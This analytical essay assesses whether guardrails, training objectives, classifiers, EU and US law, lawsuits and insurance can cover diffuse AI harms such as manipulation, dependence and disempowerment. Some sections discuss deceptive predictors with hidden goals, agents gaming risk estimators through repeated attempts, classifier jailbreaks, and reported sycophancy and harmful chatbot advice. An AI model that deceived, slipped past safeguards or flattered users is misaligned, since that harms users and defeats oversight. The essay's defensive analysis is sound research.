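*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. It therefore proposes mostly downstream remedies, which concern how societies integrate AI and meet people's economic needs. A verifier can refuse to certify a controller that would overload a power line, but it might find nothing wrong with any particular system involved in a gradual loss of control.

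Critics question whether disempowerment would go so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either require AI systems with the wrong goals or end with power in the hands of a few people. Even if wages vanish, it argues, people will still own the companies and machines, and can tax whatever AI systems earn. As long as people have the money, they will also decide which cultural products succeed. The few leaders of powerful states and AI companies would have trustworthy AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control.

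The critic adds that handing decisions to well-designed AI systems could be good for people, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The critic estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Some of these points have reasonable answers. Ownership is worth something only while a state enforces it, and someone whose savings are confiscated is in much more trouble if she can no longer earn a wage. Consumers choose what to watch, but what they watch also shapes what they want. Formal authority can outlast real power, as with the British king, in whose name the government still collects taxes. But this example also supports the critic, because British kings lost much of their power in open conflict and knew they were losing it.

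*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions gradual scenarios, because they assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If millions of people lost their jobs, they might vote for strict limits on AI or stop buying the products that pay for its development.

The critics make a good case that total disempowerment doesn't follow from the incentives alone. Their answer to the more moderate claim, that most people could lose influence, is weaker. One critic accepts that power could become heavily concentrated without anyone seizing it illegally, and a specification for individual AI systems would not cover that either.

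### Measured harms and unmeasured ones

Some harms in this group are easier to specify than others. Opinion shifts, young workers' employment and petrol margins have all been measured. Better studies could narrow the uncertainty, and a public body could then set a limit, much as the robot standard does for contact force. The choice would be controversial, but people would at least know what they were choosing between.

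Most of the numbers needed to measure gradual disempowerment do not exist. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex legislation has become. They say the thresholds beyond which human influence would be critically compromised are an open research question.

Labour's share of national income is an exception, because economists have long tracked it. But it has stayed near 60% in the US for over a century, so the record doesn't show what happens at 30%. Researchers can't find the limit by experiment, as they do in pain trials by increasing the force until it hurts. They would have to lower a country's labour share until its democracy failed, and by then it might be too late to apply the result.

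Emotional dependence is only partly measurable. Psychologists have questionnaires for it, and one experiment controlled participants' exposure to a chatbot, but it lasted four weeks, which is a short time to observe a relationship. Nobody can yet specify how much dependence is acceptable over ten years, or whether ten years of a chatbot's company is worse than ten years with little company.

### How many people are affected?

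General-purpose assistants are already widely used. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Based on the rate they found, they estimate that about 76,000 out of 100 million conversations a day would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the share of US workers who use AI has approached 50%.

Physical controllers with comparable guarantees are at a much earlier stage of development. The robot arm's shield has run on real hardware only in experiments, the neural frequency controller ran only in simulation, and ARIA dropped its plan to deploy a verified controller.

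Counting users overstates the gap in some respects, because it is better evidence of where people encounter AI now than of where the worst accident could happen. A single controller for a national grid would affect nearly everyone in the country, including people who have never used a chatbot. One failure could also kill hundreds of people, as the Texas power cuts did, whereas most flattering answers probably do no lasting damage.

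These 800 million people never had a guarantee against manipulation, dependence or lost opportunities, so restricting guarantees to physical systems doesn't remove any protection from them. A verified grid controller doesn't make a chatbot more dangerous either. But the restriction may lead researchers and funders to stop trying to cover such harms. ARIA's offer for sociotechnical research, for example, was only about 6% of its programme's budget.

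Other researchers are already doing some of the necessary work. The UK's AI Security Institute employs several of the people who ran the persuasion experiments, and economists will keep studying wages and prices whatever happens to guaranteed-safe AI. But they mostly design their studies to test whether an effect exists, and a specification also needs a measured threshold for harm. The robot standard could set force limits because researchers had already measured how much force causes pain. If nobody does similar work on dependence or persuasion, a future verifier will have no limit to check, however powerful its proof methods become.

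## Can weaker technical methods cover the remaining harms?

Even without an agreed limit on manipulation or emotional dependence, developers can estimate how likely a reply is to cause harm, train a system so that it has no incentive to cause harm, give it written rules, or restrict what it may say and who may use it. Each of these methods does without proof, physical measurement or both.

### A guardrail that estimates harm

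*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if the chance of harm might be too high. Harm is a yes-or-no event that can be described in ordinary language, such as "this reply makes the user's delusion worse". The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, each with its own estimate of the chance of harm, and reweights the theories as data arrive.

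The weighted average of these estimates can be dangerously low if the true theory has little weight. The highest estimate is always safe, but then any absurd theory can block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories by weight and keep only the plausible ones. A theory stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate among those that remain:

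P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory), over the theories kept

If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, this bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof resembles the one for a grid's barrier certificate. If the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's weight does not rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its initial value is at most δ. While the weight stays above that level, it exceeds α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory and can't use an estimate lower than the true one.

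Suppose 1,000 theories start with equal weights and the developer wants 99% confidence. Then α must be below 0.00001. A chatbot is about to agree with a man that his neighbours are spying on him. Under theories with 99.99% of the weight, the chance of harm is 0.1%. Under one theory with the remaining 0.01%, he is becoming delusional and the chance is 40%. The average is about 0.1%, but the bound is 40%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the reply.

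Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game. A program chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds to earn high rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an "explosion" that ended the game. With 1,024 theories, 95% confidence would require α below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent with α close to 1 because the guardrail blocked very little. At values in between, it did not consistently beat a guardrail that used the simple average.

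Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted up to a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. If a guardrail let a companion chatbot send messages that each carried an independent one in 10,000 risk of harm, a chatbot sending 50 messages a day would have about an 84% chance of doing harm within a year.

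The bound also holds only if the true theory is among the candidates and the guardrail computes the weights exactly. A real system would approximate the weights with a neural network. The bound needs data about harm too, and the paper leaves the question of where those data would come from to future work.

This last requirement is especially hard to meet for deception. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. While the records are correct, no data can distinguish the two theories, and a small enough α keeps both. Once the records are wrong, the data support the theory about records. A factory might have correct records until a force sensor breaks, but records of deception would probably be wrong from the first day because its victims can't report it. The guardrail could then become good at predicting complaints while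 underestimating deception.

### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing a guardrail of this general kind. The AI predictor that estimates harm could have hidden goals and lie, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a suitable training method makes this very unlikely. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

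The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if it gives an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. The odds are the chance that harm occurs divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If the limit allowed the odds to double, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million, but release one that raised a vulnerable user's risk from 30% to 46%. Someone who wanted to minimise the number of people harmed would do the reverse, so a developer would need to set different limits for different situations.

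The main theorem of the safety case concerns the training process:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious plot would need many coordinated underestimates of harm, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a plot.

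This argument is plausible for an AI system that conspires against people. It is much less relevant to a reply that encourages a delusion, because a single underestimate of the harm is enough to let the reply through. The safety case excludes honest mistakes, human misuse, adversarial queries and interactions between several predictors. It therefore would not cover flattery that an honest guardrail misclassifies as harmless, or high prices that result from several systems' combined decisions.

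LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It proposes experiments to test those assumptions but reports no results. The safety case includes a step that separates claims from facts, and it states what that step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) says that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that it can attach to other companies' models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that this funding will pay for more researchers and computing power.

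### Removing the incentive to change people

A recommender system that maximises clicks can sometimes get more of them by changing people's tastes than by catering to their existing ones. To penalise this, a developer would have to specify which changes are bad. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead propose removing the system's incentive to change tastes. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs.

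A recommendation affects clicks in two ways. People may click on the item itself, and seeing it may change their preferences and so affect later clicks. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that do not pass through preferences. Let a be the recommendation, Z(a) the preferences that result from it, and U the number of clicks. Ordinary training maximises

U(a, Z(a))

while the path-specific version maximises

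U(a, Z(d))

where d is a default action. The preferences in the second expression don't depend on the recommendation under consideration, so the system can't score better by changing them.

Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 40% of angry political ones, but a week of political videos would raise her click rate on them to 70%. If a recommender shows her one political video a day for two weeks, she clicks on an average of 2.8 in the first week and 4.9 in the second, or 7.7 in total. If it shows her cooking videos instead, she clicks on an average of 7. Ordinary training therefore leads the recommender to show her political videos. If training instead counts the clicks she would make with her initial preferences, the political total is only 5.6, and the recommender shows her cooking videos.

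Designers can freeze preferences in this way, assume a typical pattern of change, or simulate how preferences would develop under a policy they trust. Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

None of them stopped users' preferences from drifting. The simulation assumes that people come to like what they see, so even random recommendations changed preferences. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because users saw the same topics more often. An AI system without an incentive to change preferences can still change them as a side effect. For example, a recommender may show a viewer videos that radicalise her just because they interest her most.

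The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning side effects are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influence from many directions. But they say stability seems hard to prove, and a viewer who spends hours a day with one recommender may be less resistant than someone who hears from many sources.

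The same idea might help with pricing software. Farquhar and colleagues mention market prices as a possible delicate state, since the law may forbid deliberately influencing them. In the example of the two kettle shops, training could hold the rival's price at its usual high level. It would then reward a price cut without accounting for the rival's response, so the program would learn to cut prices. The experiments did not test this, and real programs might behave differently.

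A path-specific objective requires some knowledge of people, even though nobody has to measure how much harm a change in preferences does. Designers need a causal diagram and some way of observing beliefs or preferences. Experiments alone can't identify the effects over several steps, so designers also need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of a person's life are delicate. If they treated all of a user's beliefs as delicate, a chatbot would have no incentive to correct her when she is wrong about a medicine.

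### Rules, classifiers and evaluations

Written rules are easier to introduce because they don't require a list of theories or a causal diagram. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that several developers now refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas in public documents such as model cards and behavior specifications. A rule like "do not flatter the user" can cover a harm that has no unit of measurement, but the developer still has to train the model to follow the rule and test whether it does.

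OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how this can go wrong. Its written specification already told models not to be sycophantic, but an update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI later said that its usual tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

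Classifiers are separate models that check a user's request or the main model's answer and block what they recognise as harmful. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that, in a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to obtain forbidden information, classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. These are good results, but the test covered subjects such as chemical weapons, where people largely agree on what to block.

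Equally low error rates would be less useful against manipulation, which is rare and has no such clear boundary. If conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs occurred at the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a classifier that caught 95.6% of them and wrongly blocked 0.38% of the rest would block about 73,000 harmful conversations and 380,000 harmless ones in every 100 million. A developer might prefer to show a warning or have a second model review the flagged conversations.

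Developers also need to test whether their models manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) sets out a method for measuring how often a model uses manipulative cues and how conversations with it affect people's attitudes and behaviour, across different places and high-stakes subjects.

Measuring only one of these can mislead. A model may use a guilt trip that has no effect, or it may change a person's mind through false statements with no obvious manipulative cue. In the persuasion experiments, AI's advantage came mostly from the number of checkable claims it made, so a test for emotional pressure alone could miss much of it. Measuring only changes in opinion could also penalise a model for correcting a mistake.

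Classifiers can be biased or unreliable. *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog about work presented at a 2026 conference, argues that guardrails get far less scrutiny than the models they govern. Many have been proprietary, so outsiders could see only that a request was refused, not why. The post recommends testing guardrails in specific contexts and languages. A classifier that performs well in English may miss a threat in another language or block a harmless idiom.

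### Restricting outputs and uses

Developers can restrict a general-purpose system's outputs, much as they can limit a grid controller to dispatch schedules. If a bank's assistant may only choose from 256 replies that staff have approved, it conveys at most eight bits per turn, and a simple program can check that each reply is on the list. Customers with unusual problems will need to talk to a person.

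Looser limits may also help. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it was held to human length and speed. This is unusually direct evidence that an output limit can reduce influence, though it comes from an experiment. The same limit would make AI less useful to a student who wants a long explanation.

LawZero describes affordances, the means a system has of affecting the world, as one of three pillars of agency, and it aims to limit them. Its predictor mainly outputs probabilities, but even a single probability can have large effects. If the predictor publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers may stay calm and leave the risk at 5%. If it publishes 90%, they may withdraw their money and raise the risk to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge such cases and would have separate code choose between the forecasts by explicit,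 audited criteria. People would have to write those criteria, and choosing the calmer forecast means judging consequences as well as accuracy.

A company can also restrict who uses a system or what they use it for. In November 2025, Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them. Such a ban doesn't require measuring emotional dependence, but it does require a reliable way to tell who is under 18. It also takes the chatbot away from teenagers who benefited from it as well as those it harmed, and some may move to a service with fewer safeguards.

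| Method | What it assures | What people have to judge | Evidence in deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that estimates harm | A bound on the chance of harm if the true theory is included and the weights are exact, otherwise an estimate | What counts as harm, which records to trust, how much risk to allow | None yet for LawZero's design |
| Path-specific objective | No incentive to change the protected state, though side effects remain possible | Which states are delicate, which default to use | The 2022 results come from simulations |
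| Rules, classifiers and evaluations | Error rates on the cases tested | The wording of rules, which examples are harmful | Wide use, with measured results mostly for narrow topics and known failures such as sycophancy |
| Restricted outputs and uses | Near certainty about format, less about who has access | Which replies, users and purposes to allow | Already in use, but with little evidence of how much harm they prevent |

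### Loopholes and layers

Most of these methods are much closer to estimates than to full proofs, and their estimates may be least reliable when a capable AI system is trying to get past them. One of the open problems Bengio and colleagues list is how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Suppose a guardrail blocks replies with an estimated risk above 1%, and its estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A reply with a true risk of 5% gets through about 2.3% of the time. If an agent can submit 100 versions of that reply and the errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated attempts therefore make the guardrail nearly useless, even though its average accuracy has not changed.

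People also search for loopholes. In February 2025, Anthropic followed its automated test with a public challenge in which 339 participants tried to get forbidden answers from a model protected by classifiers. Four of them got past all eight levels within about a week. The 4.4% figure from the automated test fairly summarized those 10,000 attempts, but it was not an upper limit on what a determined person could do.

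Defenders of layered safety reply that no single method has to be sound. If three independent filters each miss 10% of harmful replies, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. However, filters built from similar models and data will often make the same mistakes. If one in 20 harmful replies uses a trick that defeats all three filters, the combined miss rate is at least 5%.

Layers help more when they fail for different reasons. A path-specific objective could remove some of the incentive to look for loopholes, while a guardrail could catch some of the side effects that the objective ignores. Limiting an agent to three attempts per request would cut its chance of success in the example from 90% to about 7%. A length limit could reduce the influence of a misleading reply that still got through. Together, these methods could prevent a good deal of harm from chatbots that people already use, though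 they can't guarantee safety.

A guardrail would do much less about harm that arises from many individually acceptable decisions. When 10,000 firms each hire one fewer graduate, there is no harmful reply to block, and the AI systems involved may have had no incentive to reduce hiring. Someone would have to look at the labour market as a whole, which a developer cannot build into one product.

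## Which laws and institutions cover the remaining harms?

A verifier needs a predefined limit to check against, but a court can decide that a particular harm was serious without one. Legislators have therefore been able to write rules about manipulation, emotional dependence and unfair treatment without a measured threshold. How much protection these rules give depends largely on what must be proved and who must prove it.

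### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act doesn't define "significant harm", but *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists criteria for assessing it, including how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible.

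An authority must show a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour and the harm, but it doesn't need to quantify the harm, prove intent or wait for an injury. The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot that pushes vulnerable users to exercise without rest or water. If some users are likely to follow the advice and become seriously ill, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even if the provider meant well. Another example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

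The harms that best fit these criteria are mostly the hardest for engineers to formalise. Emotional dependence can be serious enough for the ban, but nobody can specify a limit for a verifier to check. The robot standard sets limits even for contact that causes only pain, while bruises are normally too minor for the ban.

Harm spread thinly over many people is harder to cover. The guidelines mention broader societal harms, but they require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case. An AI system that misled one voter in 50 could decide a close election without harming any of those voters in a way that an authority could call significant.

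The ban also does not cover lawful persuasion or, in most cases, false statements a chatbot makes by accident. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they did not intend, fall under the ban when they are likely to cause significant harm. The Commission favours a narrow reading because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

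The guidelines, which the Commission approved in draft, are not binding (DLA Piper, 2025), so courts may read the ban differently. National authorities also need staff who can investigate a chatbot, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes growing doubts about whether they have the resources.

### Assessments that companies make themselves

Other European rules require companies to look for harm before an authority has to prove it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that providers of the most capable models must assess. This risk includes the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, so the code covers some of the harm spread thinly across many people that the ban misses.

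Companies that sign the code have to define measurable levels of risk and explain which they consider acceptable, but they choose those levels themselves. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections, fundamental rights and people's mental well-being every year, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. These duties don't cover a chatbot that is neither a platform nor a search engine, however many people use it. The Commission issued its first fine under the law in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Those breaches were much easier to prove than a poor assessment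 of risks to democracy would have been.

Under the AI Act, public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders that score credit applicants, will also have to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights. They must describe who could be harmed and what they would do about it, but they don't have to show that the harm stays below a limit. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, an EU regulation in July 2026 postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

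New York City's law on hiring software shows how little an audit requirement can achieve. Since 2023, employers have had to publish an annual audit of the tools the law covers, comparing selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same companies. Employers could therefore avoid measurement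 even though people had worked out how to do it.

### Compensation for damage to the mind, but not for lost money

A revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply across the EU from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers damage must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm.

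A diagnosis therefore helps determine which harms count, much as a force threshold does for a robot. Someone who develops clinical depression may have a claim, while someone who becomes lonelier or worse at judging evidence probably doesn't. The court then has to value the damage in money, but only after it has happened and only for that person.

The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. If a defective agent lost a man's savings and he became clinically depressed, he might be able to claim for the depression but not for the savings. Discrimination and breaches of privacy alone don't trigger liability under the directive either. Victims have to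 rely on other laws, which often require proof of fault.

It is also unclear how the directive will treat bad advice. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that information, such as media content, is not a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could likewise argue that a harmful answer is only information, and the injured user would reply that the software that produced it was defective.

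Proving the cause may be harder still. Suppose 100 in every million people develop severe delusions each year, and heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 150. The chatbot accounts for a third of the cases among heavy users. If claimants have only these statistics and must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their illness, all 150 lose, although the chatbot harmed 50 of them. If heavy use instead raises the figure to 250, the chatbot accounts for 60% of the cases, and all 250 claimants could win, including 100 who would have become ill anyway.

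The directive makes proof easier. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the claimant must still show that the link is likely, so this presumption may not help the 150.

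The new rules do not apply to products already on the market, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new regimes will operate side by side for about ten years. It reports that Germany is well advanced in adopting the directive and that Spain is at an early stage. Ireland had still not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

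The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Italy has gone ahead alone, and since 30 September 2026 people harmed by an AI system there have been able to rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the responsible party's insurer directly. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product.

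### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

American courts are already dealing with many of these questions. Over two days in October 2026, eight states and several private claimants filed 13 complaints against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that most of the alleged harms are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. The complaints also allege bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking, but less prominently. Lawyers tend to lead with physical injury even where no rule restricts claims to it.

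A family that blames a chatbot for a death may have to prove that the chatbot caused it. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop her medication and told her not to worry about worsening symptoms. The medical examiner attributed her death in February 2026 to epilepsy. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, this finding and the low level of medication in her blood do not in themselves make OpenAI legally responsible. A court may have to decide whether she would have kept taking the medication without the chatbot, and whether she would then have survived.

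There is at least a record of what ChatGPT wrote to her. Graduates whom no firm hired have no similar record, so they would struggle to bring a case even if AI had kept them from a career.

OpenAI disputes such claims on several grounds. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, it argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in three suits over a mass shooting in Florida, the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims over another death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, treating its app as a product for that purpose. Character.AI and the family that sued later agreed to settle, so no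 jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

The states' main claim is that OpenAI misled people about safety, so much of the case depends on comparing its public statements with what it knew and how ChatGPT behaved. This makes their task easier in one respect, because they can show that a statement was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused each child's injury. They also allege a public nuisance and want courts to order changes to the product, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has yet established the allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

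Oregon followed in November with a claim for at least $2.035 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) cites a report that the state based this figure on how many children use ChatGPT or have access to it. If 400,000 children had access, the claim would come to about $5,000 per child. This measures exposure rather than injury, because a child who asked for help with fractions would count as much as one whom the chatbot encouraged to self-harm. A court can still test the figure against evidence at trial, but a verifier would have to accept it as given.

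The states' earlier cases against Meta suggest that such suits can succeed on a large scale. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The settlement ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media, almost three years after most of the states had sued and 16 years after Instagram's launch. It did not bind Meta's competitors.

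### Rules for companion chatbots

California and China have written rules for one kind of product rather than one kind of harm. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a claimant who proves an injury doesn't have to put a dollar figure on it.

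China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a person to take over when a user threatened suicide. The draft also required security assessments of services with at least a million registered users.

The three-hour and two-hour intervals are exact enough for a program to enforce, but nobody derived them from a measured relation between chatting time and dependence. A teenager who talked to a chatbot for 100 minutes every morning and evening could avoid both reminders. The rules can still be useful, since lawmakers often pick round numbers and revise them later, but sensible revisions will require evidence about whether the reminders help. From July 2027, California's operators must report annually to the state on their suicide-prevention procedures.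 The reports will include how often operators refer users to crisis services, but that number could rise because more users are in distress or because chatbots have become better at detecting it.

### Incident reports and insurance

A single company may not notice that its chatbot causes a rare harm, but a regulator that collects reports from many companies might. Signatories of the EU's code must report serious incidents that their models caused or may have caused. They have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. They do not have to report lost income or false beliefs unless these also involve one of those incidents.

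California's frontier AI law, which also took effect in January 2026, is closer to the restriction on physical harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition would not cover a chatbot that isolated a million teenagers from their friends.

Insurers also have reasons to prefer harms they can measure. A standard business liability policy in the United States covers bodily injury and property damage, and many courts don't treat emotional distress alone as bodily injury. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, usually after an assessment of the system.

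Insurers worry most that many customers will have losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim every year. The expected cost is $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the total will typically be within about $1 million of that. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them once in a century, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer will owe $1 billion in the year it fails.

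Insurance can encourage safety when claims are independent of each other, because an insurer can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. If the policy excludes AI, insurance no longer has this effect, and victims depend on the company's ability to pay. The right to sue an insurer directly, which Italy provides, is of little use to them in that case.

### Prices, jobs and taxes

When software keeps prices high, liability under competition law depends mostly on whether companies coordinated. In the United States, the Justice Department accused RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, of helping landlords share private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to stop using competitors' recent private data to recommend rents. This remedy addresses data shared through a common vendor. It wouldn't help customers of two shops whose pricing programs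 separately learned not to undercut each other, because authorities would have no agreement to prove.

AI users have also brought private antitrust suits over dealings between companies. A federal judge dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users over Microsoft's cloud contract with OpenAI, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Another group of users accuses leading AI companies of unlawful collaboration, and in November a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from that case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

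The UK's market investigations are better suited to harm for which nobody is at fault. The competition authority can examine a whole market and order changes if some feature of it harms competition, even if nobody has broken the law. It doesn't have to prove an agreement between firms, but it does have to show an adverse effect, so it still needs evidence about what prices would otherwise have been. An investigation normally takes up to 18 months, and pricing software may have changed by the time it ends.

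Labour law has a similar gap. American employers with at least 100 workers must usually give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and an EU fund supports retraining when at least 200 workers lose their jobs in one event, including through automation. But neither measure helps young people whom firms never hire, because both apply only when existing workers lose their jobs. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim American unemployment insurance either, because it depends on previous earnings.

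Retraining can help those who qualify. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme for workers who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. He estimated that training raised their total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. To approve a group of workers, officials had to decide whether trade had contributed to their layoffs. A similar programme for AI would require officials to separate AI's effect on layoffs from the effects of interest rates and remote work, which economists have not managed to do conclusively. Supporting every young person without work would avoid this question but cost more.

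Taxes also work without proof that AI caused a particular loss. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour at over 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose a graduate can do some work for $40,000 before tax and software can do it for $45,000. At those rates, the graduate costs the firm $50,000 and the software $47,250, so the firm buys the software even though it costs more before tax. Equal rates would remove that incentive. They wouldn't save a job that software could do for $20,000, but the government could use the revenue to support people who lost such jobs. Those payments would replace income, but not the influence people have because the government depends on their taxes.

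### Too late and too uneven?

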